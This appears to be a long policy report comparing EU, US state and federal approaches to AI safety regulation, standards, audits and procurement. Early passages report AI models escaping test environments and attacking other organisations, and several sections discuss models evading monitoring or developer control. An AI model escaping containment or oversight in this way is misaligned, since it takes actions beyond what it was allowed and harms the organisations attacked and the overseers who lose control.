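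Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients of the safety questions, but said some developers received none because the Commission was already in close contact with them. A company that ignores a first request gets a second, and risks a fine if it fails to answer that one. Christoph puts the maximum fine for such failures at 1% of turnover, but Article 101, as enacted in 2024, sets it at 3%, the same as for other breaches.

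By then the AI Office had a more urgent problem. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). In response to the OpenAI incidents, a Commission spokesman pointed out that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not publicly raised that possibility over specific incidents before.

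In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the breaches. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

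Both companies had signed the code, so signing does not protect a company from scrutiny after a serious incident. It is less clear whether the Act covers what happened. The Act exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. But Article 55 expressly includes systemic risks from a model's development, and Stanciuc reports that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, signatories will have no legal duty to keep their promise to manage risks during testing, because the Commission can fine companies for breaking the Act but not for breaking the code itself.

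The Commission has not announced any fines under these powers, but after four months that is weak evidence of leniency. Christoph points out that the Commission opened several cases under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, without fining anyone in the first year. But the AI Office has few staff for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. A report by the non-profit Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office is to get adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process, but it will also have more AI systems to supervise.

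### Harmonised standards and the delay

A harmonised standard would give companies the presumption of conformity that the code does not. The Commission asks a European standards organisation to write one to support a particular law. Technical committees draft the text, national standards bodies vote on it, and the Commission checks whether it fits the law. The presumption applies once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and only for the requirements the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 does not have this status, even though it is an international standard.

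| Way to show compliance with Article 55 | Who writes it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Independent experts, in a process run by the AI Office | Helps to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption |
| Alternative means | The company itself | The company must convince the Commission that its measures are adequate |
| Harmonised standard | European standards organisations, at the Commission's request | The company counts as compliant unless someone shows otherwise |

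Nobody has yet produced a harmonised standard for the Article 55 duties. The standards furthest along are for a different part of the Act, the rules on high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission requested those standards in 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025, but the committees fell behind.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the European Parliament voted in June to postpone them, by 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions. The Omnibus moved the date to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its preamble attributes the delay to the late arrival of standards and other guidance, and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

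No company has to use harmonised standards, yet legislators postponed binding duties partly because the standards weren't ready. In that respect the standards had more practical influence than the code, which companies could use from the start. The delay also gives companies that would like the duties to start later a reason to slow the standards down, and these companies have employees on the committees that write them. That doesn't show that anyone stalled on purpose, since writing technical tests for something like fairness is hard and the committees need broad agreement.

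### When private standards become part of the law

The EU's Court of Justice first had to decide what kind of document a harmonised standard is in a case about a damaged building in Dublin. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre using crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell after construction, and the floors and walls cracked. The builder spent about €1.5 million on repairs and sued the supplier. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU court whether it could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone, given that a private organisation had written it.

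In *James Elliott* (C-613/14, 2016), the Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret harmonised standards. It held that they form part of EU law because the Commission initiates and supervises them and they have legal effects once it publishes their references. Meeting a standard creates a legal presumption that helps a product reach the market, but the court held that this presumption does not settle whether goods were of adequate quality under national sales law. By the same logic, a company that followed every AI standard could still lose a contract case over a faulty system.

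This ruling raised a question about access, because standards organisations sell their texts. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, on toy safety and on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, citing copyright. The Court of Justice overturned the refusal in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024). It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people must be able to find out what the law requires of them and of others. The court did not decide whether standards can be copyrighted.

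Standards organisations fund their work by selling standards, and they worry that free access will end that income. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have sued the Commission over the release of standards that contain their material. The dispute matters for AI because European committees build partly on ISO texts. If ISO withheld them, the committees would have to write more themselves and would probably take even longer. But a rejected job applicant who suspects the software was biased has good reason to read the standard its maker claims to have followed, and shouldn't have to buy it.

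Anyone can read the Code of Practice online for free, so it avoids the access problem. It is uncertain whether the reasoning in *James Elliott* would extend to it. The Commission organised the drafting and assesses the result, much as it does with standards. But the code gives no presumption of conformity, and since the Omnibus the Commission can no longer approve it by a binding act, so a court would have less reason to call it part of EU law.

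### Is this a good way to make rules?

Regulators call this arrangement co-regulation. Legislators set the duties, and outside experts and companies help work out the details. Supporters can point out that the code took less than a year to write and made loss of control a compulsory subject of risk assessment a year before the escapes of summer 2026. Parliament would have struggled to agree on a list of tests that quickly, let alone keep it up to date. Companies also know things about their models that officials don't, and a company with a better method than the code's can use its own method and explain why.

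The high-risk standards weaken the argument that co-regulation is fast, because they are also co-regulation and are years late. The code may have been quicker because a small group of appointed experts drafted it, whereas many national bodies have to negotiate a standard. But drafting the code this way gave a few unelected people a lot of influence over what the law means in practice.

Critics of co-regulation also object to who takes part. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) argued that standards committees would make value-laden decisions about fundamental rights despite having little expertise in them, and that civil society groups rarely have the means to participate. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that companies and consultancies supplied more than half the members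 of the European committee on AI standards. Few charities can afford to send someone to years of meetings as companies can, though the membership figures don't prove that industry got its way.

The incidents of 2026 have shifted attention towards verification. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain, two other organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies report about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those reports, including evaluation results and the amount of computing power companies use. The AI Office already has the legal power to test models itself, but an evaluation unit of 36 people will have to accept many of the companies' results without checking them.

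## How do US state laws use voluntary methods?

California's attorney general can sue a developer for departing from a safety framework that the developer wrote, whereas breaking the EU's Code of Practice is not an offence in itself. Texas and, originally, Colorado instead rewarded companies for following voluntary methods written by others.

The Texas and Colorado laws apply to businesses that build or use many kinds of AI, while the California, New York and Illinois laws apply to the few companies that train frontier models.

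### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

The Texas law, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits a short list of abuses, such as developing AI intended to encourage people to harm themselves. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance or another recognised risk management framework. The statute refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile for generative AI, a supplement to the main framework. NIST, a federal agency, can therefore change the terms of the defence without Texas amending its law.

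This law probably gives companies only a weak incentive to run a careful NIST programme. Most of its prohibitions depend on intent, and a company that intends to harm people is unlikely to be running such a programme. A developer that skips the cyber test risks little under the law unless somebody can show that it intended its model to help criminals.

A safe harbour would be more useful to companies if it covered lawsuits they expect to face. Fryc describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would protect AI companies from product liability claims. To qualify, developers would have to test and audit their systems in line with industry best practices and send the attorney general a data sheet covering intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and the results of adversarial testing. Many companies would find this worthwhile, but an injured customer could then lose a claim because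 the developer had followed practices that its own industry devised.

Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, covered systems that help decide who gets things like jobs and loans. It required businesses using these systems to run a risk management programme based on a recognised framework. It also gave developers, users and others a defence against the attorney general if they found and corrected a violation while following such a framework. For businesses using the systems, the defence mostly rewarded work they already had to do. It gave developers an incentive to follow a framework, because the Act did not require them to run the programme.

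Colorado postponed the act from February to June 2026. In March 2026 the state's working group proposed removing both the requirement to follow outside standards and the defence for doing so. No company had yet had to comply, so the proposal is little evidence of whether such provisions work. It may have more to do with the unpopularity of broad AI laws. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that state legislators had retreated from wide-ranging measures, including efforts to hold developers accountable for biased systems, after governors objected to the burden on industry. The legislators returned with narrower bills.

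### Which companies and risks SB 53 covers

California retreated in a similar way. SB 1047, its first frontier AI bill, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that regulation should rest on empirical analysis of where AI was heading, and asked a group of experts for advice. In September 2025 he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

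California's legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It therefore made publication a legal duty (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Most of the law's duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

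The law is concerned with catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
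- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can easily get elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

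Under these conditions, if criminals directed a model step by step in a cyberattack on a chain of hospitals, the attack would probably fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk however many patients died, because humans were overseeing the model. The EU's code covers offensive cyber capability whether or not a human is in charge. A California developer may promise to test for attacks directed by humans, but it is uncertain whether the state could enforce that promise, since SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks.

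### What developers must publish

A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes its approach to:

- using national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices;
- setting capability thresholds and assessing whether a model has reached them;
- applying safeguards, and reviewing whether they are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
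- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that someone would need to steal in order to run the model;
- responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
- managing risks from in-house use, including models that get around oversight.

Voluntary standards enter the law through the first item. A developer may decline to use them, but it must comply with whatever framework it publishes. If that framework commits it to following ISO/IEC 42001, the standard arguably becomes compulsory for that developer. Fryc found frontier AI bills in several states, including Utah and Tennessee, that would go further by requiring frameworks to incorporate outside standards, though the bills don't name NIST's or ISO's.

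Developers may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They must review the framework at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change.

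Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from in-house use.

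Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer to escape monitoring counts if the model does it outside a test designed to provoke it and this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, as OpenAI's did in 2026, might not count under either condition if nobody was hurt.

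### Fines and the meaning of "violation"

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or compliance, or failing to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Employees who work on critical safety risks can sue the company themselves if it retaliates against them for reporting dangers or breaches. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same reporting duties, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones.

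For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be at least 3%. The total penalty under SB 53 therefore depends heavily on how a court would count violations, and the statute doesn't define "violation". If a developer promised a cyber test before every release and skipped it for three models, the state could argue that the developer committed three violations. The developer could answer that it made one mistaken decision. The statute also doesn't specify whether a violation that continues for months counts once or many times.

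It is also unclear which version of a framework binds a developer during the 30 days it has to publish a change. Suppose a developer drops the cyber test internally, releases a model the following week and publishes the new framework two weeks later. The developer would say it had followed the framework in force, while the state could argue that only the published text counted. A developer that broke its own framework by honest mistake might still be liable, because the good-faith exception covers false statements but not failures to follow the framework. Outsiders have already alleged breaches of SB 53.

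### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished its law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the bill's two main provisions required developers that spent at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and to implement "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster. A court could therefore have found a developer's safeguards too weak even if the developer had followed its own protocol.

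Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the amendment became law in March 2026 and aligned New York's law with California's. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, had praised the earlier version's reasonableness standard as an improvement on California's SB 53. New York also dropped compulsory audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes this to months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry.

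Illinois then brought audits back. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It copies California's thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and its list of framework subjects almost word for word. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the main differences between the three laws:

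| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

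The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor with access to expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The developer must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. But it may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

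The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the duties on frameworks and reporting, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. An auditor could discover that a developer had skipped a cyber test it promised in its framework. The audit duty doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the test was hard enough, or whether a developer that promised no test should have run one.

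Developers may also struggle to find auditors. Latham & Watkins points out that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives audit firms a reason to be lenient even when no fee depends on the result. The first audits aren't due until 2028, so there is no evidence yet on how strict they will be.

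### The case for "trust but verify"

The experts whom Newsom convened called their approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind it. AI changes so quickly that legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. Companies also hold much of the technical expertise. The state therefore lets them design their own risk management, makes them disclose the evidence behind it and gives public bodies a way to check their claims. On this view, SB 53 needn't contain the final rules, because it is partly a way to collect evidence that can inform later laws.

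The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that SB 53 largely codifies what major companies already claim to do, which puts companies on an equal footing. A company that runs expensive tests has reason to welcome a law that penalises rivals for falsely claiming to run them.

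SB 53 is weak on verification because officials receive incident reports, summaries and whistleblower tips but, unlike the EU's AI Office, have no power to test a model themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The governor's experts had warned that transparency alone was insufficient, citing tobacco companies that distorted what the public knew about smoking.

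A version of SB 53 discussed in July 2025 proposed annual audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The enacted law doesn't include them. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

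The main objection to SB 53 is that it lets companies write their own rules and sets no level of safety, which better verification wouldn't change. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. SB 53 would not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it found in a model already on the market.

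A developer might not be able to comply by doing nothing, because a framework must describe its approach to "applying mitigations" and a court might reject one that described none. But very weak safeguards could satisfy that requirement. The law can also penalise a company that makes demanding promises and breaks one, but not a rival that promised little. The main checks on weak promises are public criticism and the possibility that a plaintiff will use a framework as evidence in a negligence suit.

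Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, under which the state makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge it. The analogy is helpful, but investors who read a worrying prospectus can decline to invest, while patients in a hospital that somebody attacks with an AI model may never have dealt with its developer. Reading the developer's framework would not have protected those patients. Disclosure can help them only if customers, journalists or legislators put pressure on the developer before an attack.

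Defenders of SB 53 are right that a detailed list of compulsory tests could soon be out of date, but legislators had another option. New York's original standard of reasonableness would have let courts compare a developer's conduct with that of careful developers at the time. Developers would have been less certain what the law required, and judges would have had to decide difficult technical questions. But the standard would have set a minimum that companies could not lower by editing their own documents.

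### Federal preemption

Congress could override, or preempt, all of these laws, but had not done so by early December 2026. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) recounts that two attempts in Congress to preempt state AI policy had already failed when the White House published its own framework in March 2026. In it, the White House listed policies that it considered "minimally burdensome" and wanted Congress to enact in place of the states' rules.

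The debate continued after Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a federal framework for frontier AI. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that any federal law must replace the states' rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. After the November midterm elections, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicted that the patchwork would survive, but that the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Any such law would probably need the president's agreement. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that it would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

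The complaint about a patchwork is weaker for frontier AI than for AI law in general, because the three states' laws are so similar. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". According to Dougherty (2026), legislators estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. A developer is therefore unlikely to write a separate framework for them.

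The effect of preemption would depend on what Congress enacted in place of state laws. If it copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, Illinois would lose its audit requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that Congress can take years to update a law, whereas state legislatures amend theirs often. If a federal law leaves Illinois's law in force, Illinois will let developers comply with the federal rules instead, but only if those rules are substantially equivalent and include independent audits. California's similar provision covers only incident reporting.

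California's legislators are trying to strengthen SB 53. On 7 December 2026 they introduced several AI bills, including AB 1, the ASSURE Act. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses AB 1 and says it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. He also supports SB 27, a more aggressive bill that would limit the share of computing power developers use for AI research and set minimum spending on safety. SB 27 could also lead to government-set limits on model capabilities.

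## How do government contracts and executive pressure make a method compulsory?

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, but the US government can require companies to follow a previously voluntary method as a condition of selling to it. The Defense Department has done this with cybersecurity for about a decade, and at first it relied on suppliers to assess themselves, with poor results. Federal contract terms for AI are much newer. In 2026 the Trump administration also influenced the release of AI models without using contracts.

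### From a contract term to a fraud case

The government names the method in its contract, usually by incorporating it by reference. A "flow-down" clause requires the supplier to put the same term in its subcontracts, so the method also binds firms that have never dealt with the government. The supplier states that it complies before it wins the contract or when it asks for payment.

A false statement of compliance can cost far more than an ordinary breach of contract. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't protect itself by declining to check, but it isn't liable for an honest mistake. The falsehood must also be material to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*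 (2016), the Supreme Court held that if officials knew about a violation and paid in full anyway, that is strong evidence the violation wasn't material.

Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Many of them are employees, who know things that auditors would struggle to find. If a developer promises an agency that it will run the cyber test, skips it, and then certifies that it ran it, an engineer who knew about this could sue. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking such a promise.

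### Self-assessment in defence cybersecurity

NIST Special Publication 800-171, published in 2015, lists security requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, such as technical drawings of military equipment. Most of its 110 requirements are specific safeguards, and only a few concern risk assessment. NIST wrote it for agencies to use in contracts, so it was never as voluntary as NIST's AI framework, but companies did not have to follow it until a contract required them to.

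The Defense Department made NIST's cybersecurity guidance, SP 800-171, compulsory through a standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. Contractors had until the end of 2017 to implement the requirements. They also had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and include the clause in subcontracts that involved protected information. The clause applied whichever edition of the guidance was current when the department invited bids. In May 2024, just before NIST issued a major revision, the department had to make an exception that kept contractors on the previous edition. Without it, NIST's revision would have changed the terms of new defence contracts.

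For several years hardly anyone checked whether contractors complied. The department accepted a written security plan and a plan for closing any gaps, but set no deadline for closing them. In 2019 its inspector general audited a small sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently use the required safeguards. The weaknesses included poor passwords, missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and known but unfixed security flaws. Contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance before awarding contracts.

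From November 2020, contractors had to score themselves and enter the result in a government database before they could win new work. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it doesn't meet, depending on how much the gap matters for security. The deductions add up to 313, so the lowest possible score is −203. Here is the calculation for an imaginary parts manufacturer with five gaps, all of them among the failures that the department's assessors have reported as most common:

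| Gap | Points lost |
|---|---|
| It doesn't scan its systems for vulnerabilities | 5 |
| It doesn't periodically assess its risks | 3 |
| It uses multifactor authentication only for administrators and remote users | 3 (5 if it used none) |
| It encrypts the information, but with software not validated to the federal standard | 3 (5 if it used none) |
| It has never tested its plan for responding to incidents | 1 |
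| Total | 15 |

The manufacturer's score is 110 − 15 = 95. That looks respectable, even though the company neither looks for weaknesses in its systems nor works out what an attacker could do with them. But the score gave the department a specific figure that could turn out to be false, which a general promise of "adequate security" did not.

### What happened when somebody checked

MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself 104 points in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. According to the Justice Department, the company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the False Claims Act case. In another case, the government alleged that Georgia Tech had submitted a score of 98 for an imaginary computing environment, not for the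 systems its researchers used. The university's research corporation contested the claims and later settled for $875,000, without a court ruling on them.

Fraud cases feature the worst scores, and the inspector general's sample was small, so neither source shows how accurate the average self-assessment was. Still, differences of interpretation are unlikely to explain an error of 246 points on a scale of 313. A buyer comparing bids could not have detected it.

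The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it began writing into contracts in November 2025. For most contracts that involve the protected information, it plans to have an accredited outside firm check the same 110 requirements every three years. A senior official of the contractor must also affirm every year that it still complies, which is another statement that could be false. The first year relied mainly on self-assessment, and outside certification is scheduled to become the normal requirement from 10 November 2026.

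CMMC also limits which gaps can remain open and for how long. A contractor with at least 88 points can get a conditional certificate and 180 days to finish the work, but it may leave open only most of the one-point requirements and encryption that lacks federal validation. The manufacturer with 95 points would therefore fail until it started scanning, assessed its risks and extended multifactor authentication to everyone. It could then get a conditional certificate with a score of 106.

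So with outside checks, a plan to improve is no longer enough for a contractor to qualify. It is too early to say whether the checks have reduced the theft of military secrets, and nobody has published a before-and-after comparison that could settle it. The department estimated that assessments would cost a small firm roughly $100,000 over three years, excluding the security measures, which contractors were already required to have. It expected more than 76,000 companies to need outside certification eventually, but only several hundred had it by late 2025. In January 2025 the inspector general found flaws in the process for authorising assessment firms. As with the audits in Illinois, the company under assessment chooses and pays the assessor.

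### What federal AI contracts require

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. For "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who receives benefits, agencies must test the system before use, write an impact assessment and monitor the results. They must stop using a system that doesn't meet these requirements unless a senior official grants a waiver. M-25-22 covers purchasing. It directed agencies to include certain terms in their AI contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). Neither memorandum binds developers directly, but agencies have to ask them for information in order to assess their models.

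The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing agreements for the rest of the government, drafted a standard clause for this purpose in March 2026. The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to supply, on request, documentation consistent with NIST's AI risk framework, along with whatever else the agency needed for its impact assessment. This duty covered only existing commercial documents, so a developer that had skipped the cyber test could have supplied an account of the tests it did run.

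GSA revised the draft in June and issued a final version in late September as a "class deviation", which lets it use the clause before formal rulemaking. The clause has been mandatory for new contracts since 19 October. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause applies when the government buys a large language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and the model handles government data. Contractors must pass the clause down to subcontractors that work on such a model, document how they vetted those subcontractors, and report material violations within 72 hours.

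*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a clause that requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails. The duties described do not include following NIST's AI framework or any other named risk method. The government may run its own automated tests for safety, bias and anything else it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. An agency with enough expertise could therefore run the cyber test itself, but nothing requires it to.

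The False Claims Act applies to AI suppliers as it does to defence contractors, but the wording of the clause will make many cases harder to prove. It is easier to establish whether a company scanned its systems than whether it made reasonable efforts to train an objective model, which is a matter of opinion. A prosecutor would also have to show that the company knew its claim was false. A case against a company that concealed weakened guardrails would be easier to prove, because the clause sets a deadline for reporting them.

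Some of the remaining requirements are vaguer still. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA removed most mentions of these principles from the clause, but contractors must still supply related documentation and testing methods on request. The government also reserves the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says this phrase could mean very different things to different people. A supplier would find it hard to design a test for such content in advance.

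### When the buyer weakens a safeguard

The March draft would also have overridden some of developers' voluntary safety measures. It gave the government a licence to use a model for "any lawful Government purpose" and took precedence over the developer's terms of service. Under the draft, the model "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Suppliers would not have had to retrain a model, but they could not have relied on their usage policies to refuse a lawful request. JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* points out that the contractor would also have been responsible for any company that provided the AI system, even one that was not its subcontractor.

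A developer might allow only vetted security specialists to use its model for writing software exploits because its safety framework says wider access would be too dangerous. If an agency wanted the same capability for a large group of staff, it could have argued under the March draft that the restriction was a discretionary policy and demanded its removal. The developer might have replied that SB 53 requires it to comply with its published framework. But that argument might not have worked, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity.

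The GSA's draft AI clause appeared soon after a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), the department had reportedly demanded permission to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology.

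The government has a serious case. Voters can remove a government that abuses a lawful power, but they have no say over a company's usage policy, and a soldier or investigator can't depend on a tool whose maker may object to the mission. But the law often doesn't yet address what a new model can do, and the developer may know that the model is too unreliable for a particular use. A rule against refusals would treat a restriction based on test results the same way as one based on the company's political preferences.

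After suppliers objected, GSA dropped both the broad licence and the ban on refusals from the June draft (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The new licence covered only the purposes of the contract (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). The final clause still takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, but it contains much less that could conflict with them. In October GSA also expanded its purchasing agreement with Anthropic, giving agencies a 40% discount on usage of Claude models (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Even a very large customer may find it hard to do without one of the few companies that make the best models.

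### Pressure without a contract

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told agencies to create a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and the defence of sensitive government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

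The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. It also identifies weaknesses in a voluntary system: developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the dangers.

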